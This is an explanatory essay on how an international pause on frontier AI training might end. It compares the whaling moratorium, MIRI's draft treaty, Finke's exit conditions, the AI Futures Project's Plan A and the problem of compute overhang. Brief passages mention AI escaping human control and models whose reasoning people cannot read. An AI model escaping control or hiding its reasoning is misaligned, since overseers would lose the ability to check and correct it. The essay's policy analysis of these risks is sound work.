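In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. It promised to assess the effects by 1990 and consider new limits. Its scientists developed a cautious method for setting catches, which the commission accepted in 1994 but has never used. Lifting the moratorium takes a three-quarters majority, and many members now oppose whaling on principle, whatever the state of the whale population, so the temporary measure has become permanent in practice without a vote to make it permanent.

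Governments that opposed the whaling moratorium found ways around it. Norway had formally objected to it and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan continued to hunt under an exemption for scientific research. In 2018 the International Whaling Commission voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling. Japan left the commission on 30 June 2019 and began commercial hunting in its own waters the next day. The moratorium still protects most whales from most countries, but partial success would be worth much less with AI, because a single country could create a dangerous model.

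MIRI's draft could become permanent in much the same way. It has no end date, and members would hold a review conference every three years. Only a consensus of the executive council could amend the agreement, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place even if the other wanted to lift it. The drafters value this as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the rules.

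A government that lost patience could still leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A country leaving to build powerful AI would have little reason to comply with that requirement. The draft's rules on the use of force would therefore still apply to countries that had left.

Leaving out a withdrawal clause would not reliably stop a country from leaving. Under the general law of treaties, a country can sometimes leave because of an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside the agreement suddenly had a realistic chance of overtaking its members.

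### How often countries leave treaties

Finke surveyed nine arms control and environmental treaties and found that none set out specific conditions that would end the whole treaty. Most have rules for how one country may leave. Several arms treaties allow this when "extraordinary events" have endangered a country's "supreme interests", and each government can judge for itself whether that has happened. In 2002 the United States used such a clause to leave the 30-year-old Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it wanted to build missile defences. By contrast, no country has left the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

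Withdrawal is common enough that drafters should plan for it. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. In a 2019 study of 493 international organisations, Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found about 200 withdrawals since 1945. Countries were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members, and when other countries had already left. An AI moratorium might unravel especially quickly, because one departure would give the remaining countries a new rival to fear.

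A treaty can keep its members and still fail to achieve its aims. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues combined 82 of the better studies of treaties' effects. They found that agreements on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, while those in other fields mostly did not. Enforcement was the only design choice that appeared able to improve the weaker agreements. The treaties differ too much for these findings to predict how an AI moratorium would fare, but the findings suggest that a well-chosen end date cannot make up for weak enforcement.

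### Letting a new organisation set the conditions

Finke judges possible exit conditions by four properties, listed here from most to least important. First, a condition should be accurate, meaning that it tracks whether the danger has fallen even when companies try to game it. Second, it should leave governments enough freedom that they are willing to join the moratorium. Third, it should be verifiable, so that everyone can tell when developers have met it. Fourth, it should preferably have worked in earlier treaties. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

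| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
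| Conditions set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are one researcher's judgements, and some look generous. For example, incidents are highly verifiable only if people can agree whether an AI system or its user caused the harm.

No option scores well on everything, so Finke combines several. Countries would limit training compute for five years and use that time to establish an organisation that proposes conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes control. If governments could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

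Finke's model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries promised to study the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. They agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would reverse the order, because AI develops too fast for governments to study it before restricting it.

The plan lets negotiations begin without a definition of safety, but it only postpones the argument over one. A government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Better software might also make the compute limit too loose before the five years end.

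Finke would let a country withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. This would let members respond before an outsider with newly acquired chips overtook them. In a sample of 86 international agreements that Finke cites, about 72% of notice periods were longer. Four months would give the remaining members much less time to react to a withdrawal than MIRI's 12 months. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

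### Plan A

The AI Futures Project also thinks a slowdown needs a planned end. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July that the group wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group's announcement in *ai 2040 plan a* describes its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They declare their computing power and briefly halt new training, then let companies resume in data centres that both countries can monitor. Companies publish their research methods but not their models' weights. The two governments gradually raise a shared ceiling on capability until 2035, when AI matches the best human experts and they pause. They use those systems for safety research until the pause ends in 2040. Plan A would therefore let AI become far more capable before the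 long pause begins.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the timing in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The longer a deal lasts, the more likely it is to collapse. He also accepts the project's estimate that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, which a cheating government could use to reach a dangerous capability in somewhat over a decade. Meanwhile, training would come to require few enough resources to be hidden. Delay would also prolong other dangers that AI might help reduce, such as engineered pandemics.

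The alternative, which the project calls Plan S, is to pause for years or decades any work that makes frontier models more capable. Plan A, as quoted in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, takes Plan S seriously but says it would "plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another race. Plan A prefers versions of Plan S whose members plan from the beginning to resume that work.

History gives that forecast only limited support. Alexander cites New START and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left in 2018. But successive treaties limited American and Russian long-range weapons for about three decades. Plan A also proposes an agreement that would have to last 11 years, about as long as it expects Plan S to survive. A possible reply is that governments would have more reason to keep a deal that gave them better AI every year.

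The choice depends even more on whether advanced AI would help make its successors safe. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably not solve this problem in a decade, but that large numbers of trustworthy AI systems doing the research might solve it in a few years. If they failed, Plan A would allow the pause to continue indefinitely. MIRI's drafters think early systems might not be capable or trustworthy enough for this work, and call relying on them "an irresponsible gamble". They expect a five-year pause to reduce the risk, but perhaps not enough.

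Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5–20%. Even if they did, Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### Compute overhang

A pause in training does not necessarily stop companies from installing chips. If installed compute doubles every six months, a pause of *m* months multiplies it by

2^(*m*/6).

Compute doubles four times during a two-year pause, so there is 16 times as much at the end as at the start. Developers could use this compute overhang to carry out much larger training runs, or many more experiments, as soon as the pause ended.

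The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The last column of the table applies this estimate to an explosion that would have taken a year if there had been no pause.

| Length of pause | Installed compute at the end | Length of the intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 7 months |
| 1 year | 4 times | 4½ months |
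| 2 years | 16 times | 7½ weeks |
| 5 years | 1,024 times | 3 days |

The five-year figure is a long extrapolation from the estimate, and chip production might not keep up. But Tom Davidson calculates in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that under Plan A itself, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal broke down, an intelligence explosion that would once have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040. Governments would have little time to notice a mistake, and each would be tempted to move first in case its rival did.

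How much this matters depends on the danger without a pause. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to cause extinction, speeding it up could hardly make matters worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion, a failed pause could create a new danger.

The usual reply is that safety research also advances during a pause. In Gan's model of agreements between two countries, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger from every later AI model to about 36% of what it would have been, and two years cut it to about 13%. More compute also has a smaller effect on speed in Gan's model. After a two-year pause, going from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human experts would take about six and a half months instead of 18.

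The pause is clearly worthwhile on these numbers, but those numbers depend on how much protection safety research provides, which nobody has measured. The model also assumes that the danger of creating a stronger system depends on how much capability rises, not on how quickly. It therefore leaves out part of Davidson's concern, which is that people could not keep up.

### Restarting in stages

An overhang is much less dangerous if developers cannot use it all at once. Finke would raise the compute limit in steps, each with its own condition, so governments could stop again if a new model caused alarm. MIRI's drafters likewise put safety research and preparation for social disruption before any return to building superintelligence.

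The extra compute could even make a restart safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows that a company can repeat its original path of development with a smaller share of a larger stock of chips. Suppose it would have spent half its compute on improving capabilities. After a two-year pause, the share it needs to progress at the original speed is

50% ÷ 16 ≈ 3%.

It could use the other 97% for safety research and customers. In one of Gan's examples, a company first devotes all its compute to safety research, then repeats the original path with all spare compute going to safety. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all the value from the first two years. The result again depends on assumptions about how productive safety research is.

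Governments could enforce a similar restart by limiting the compute that companies spend on capabilities. Suppose that after a two-year pause they set the limit at the pre-pause level and doubled it every three months. Total compute would still be doubling every six months, so companies would need another two years to use the whole overhang. Independent evaluators could test the newest models before each increase.

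A staged restart works only while countries continue to accept limits and inspections. If the moratorium collapses, the whole overhang becomes available at once. Plan A would therefore make the new computing power easy to destroy. China would build its new data centres in Canada, within reach of the US military, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, within reach of China's military. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other country to keep running. Kokotajlo wants the new data centres destroyed if the deal fails, so that both countries return to roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

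Davidson doubts that governments would carry this out. A country that discovered cheating would have to act within days, and would expect to lose its own data centres in return. The cheater might already have copied its models elsewhere. Governments would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, and by then these might make up most of the economy.

Davidson tentatively prefers freezing the construction of chips and data centres first and letting software improve slowly. This would prevent most of the overhang and help keep the response window from shrinking. However, better software can leak to secret projects, and developers with limited compute might turn to smaller models whose reasoning people cannot read. Davidson's main argument is that governments could lift the freeze later if it proved a mistake, but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data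 centres once built.
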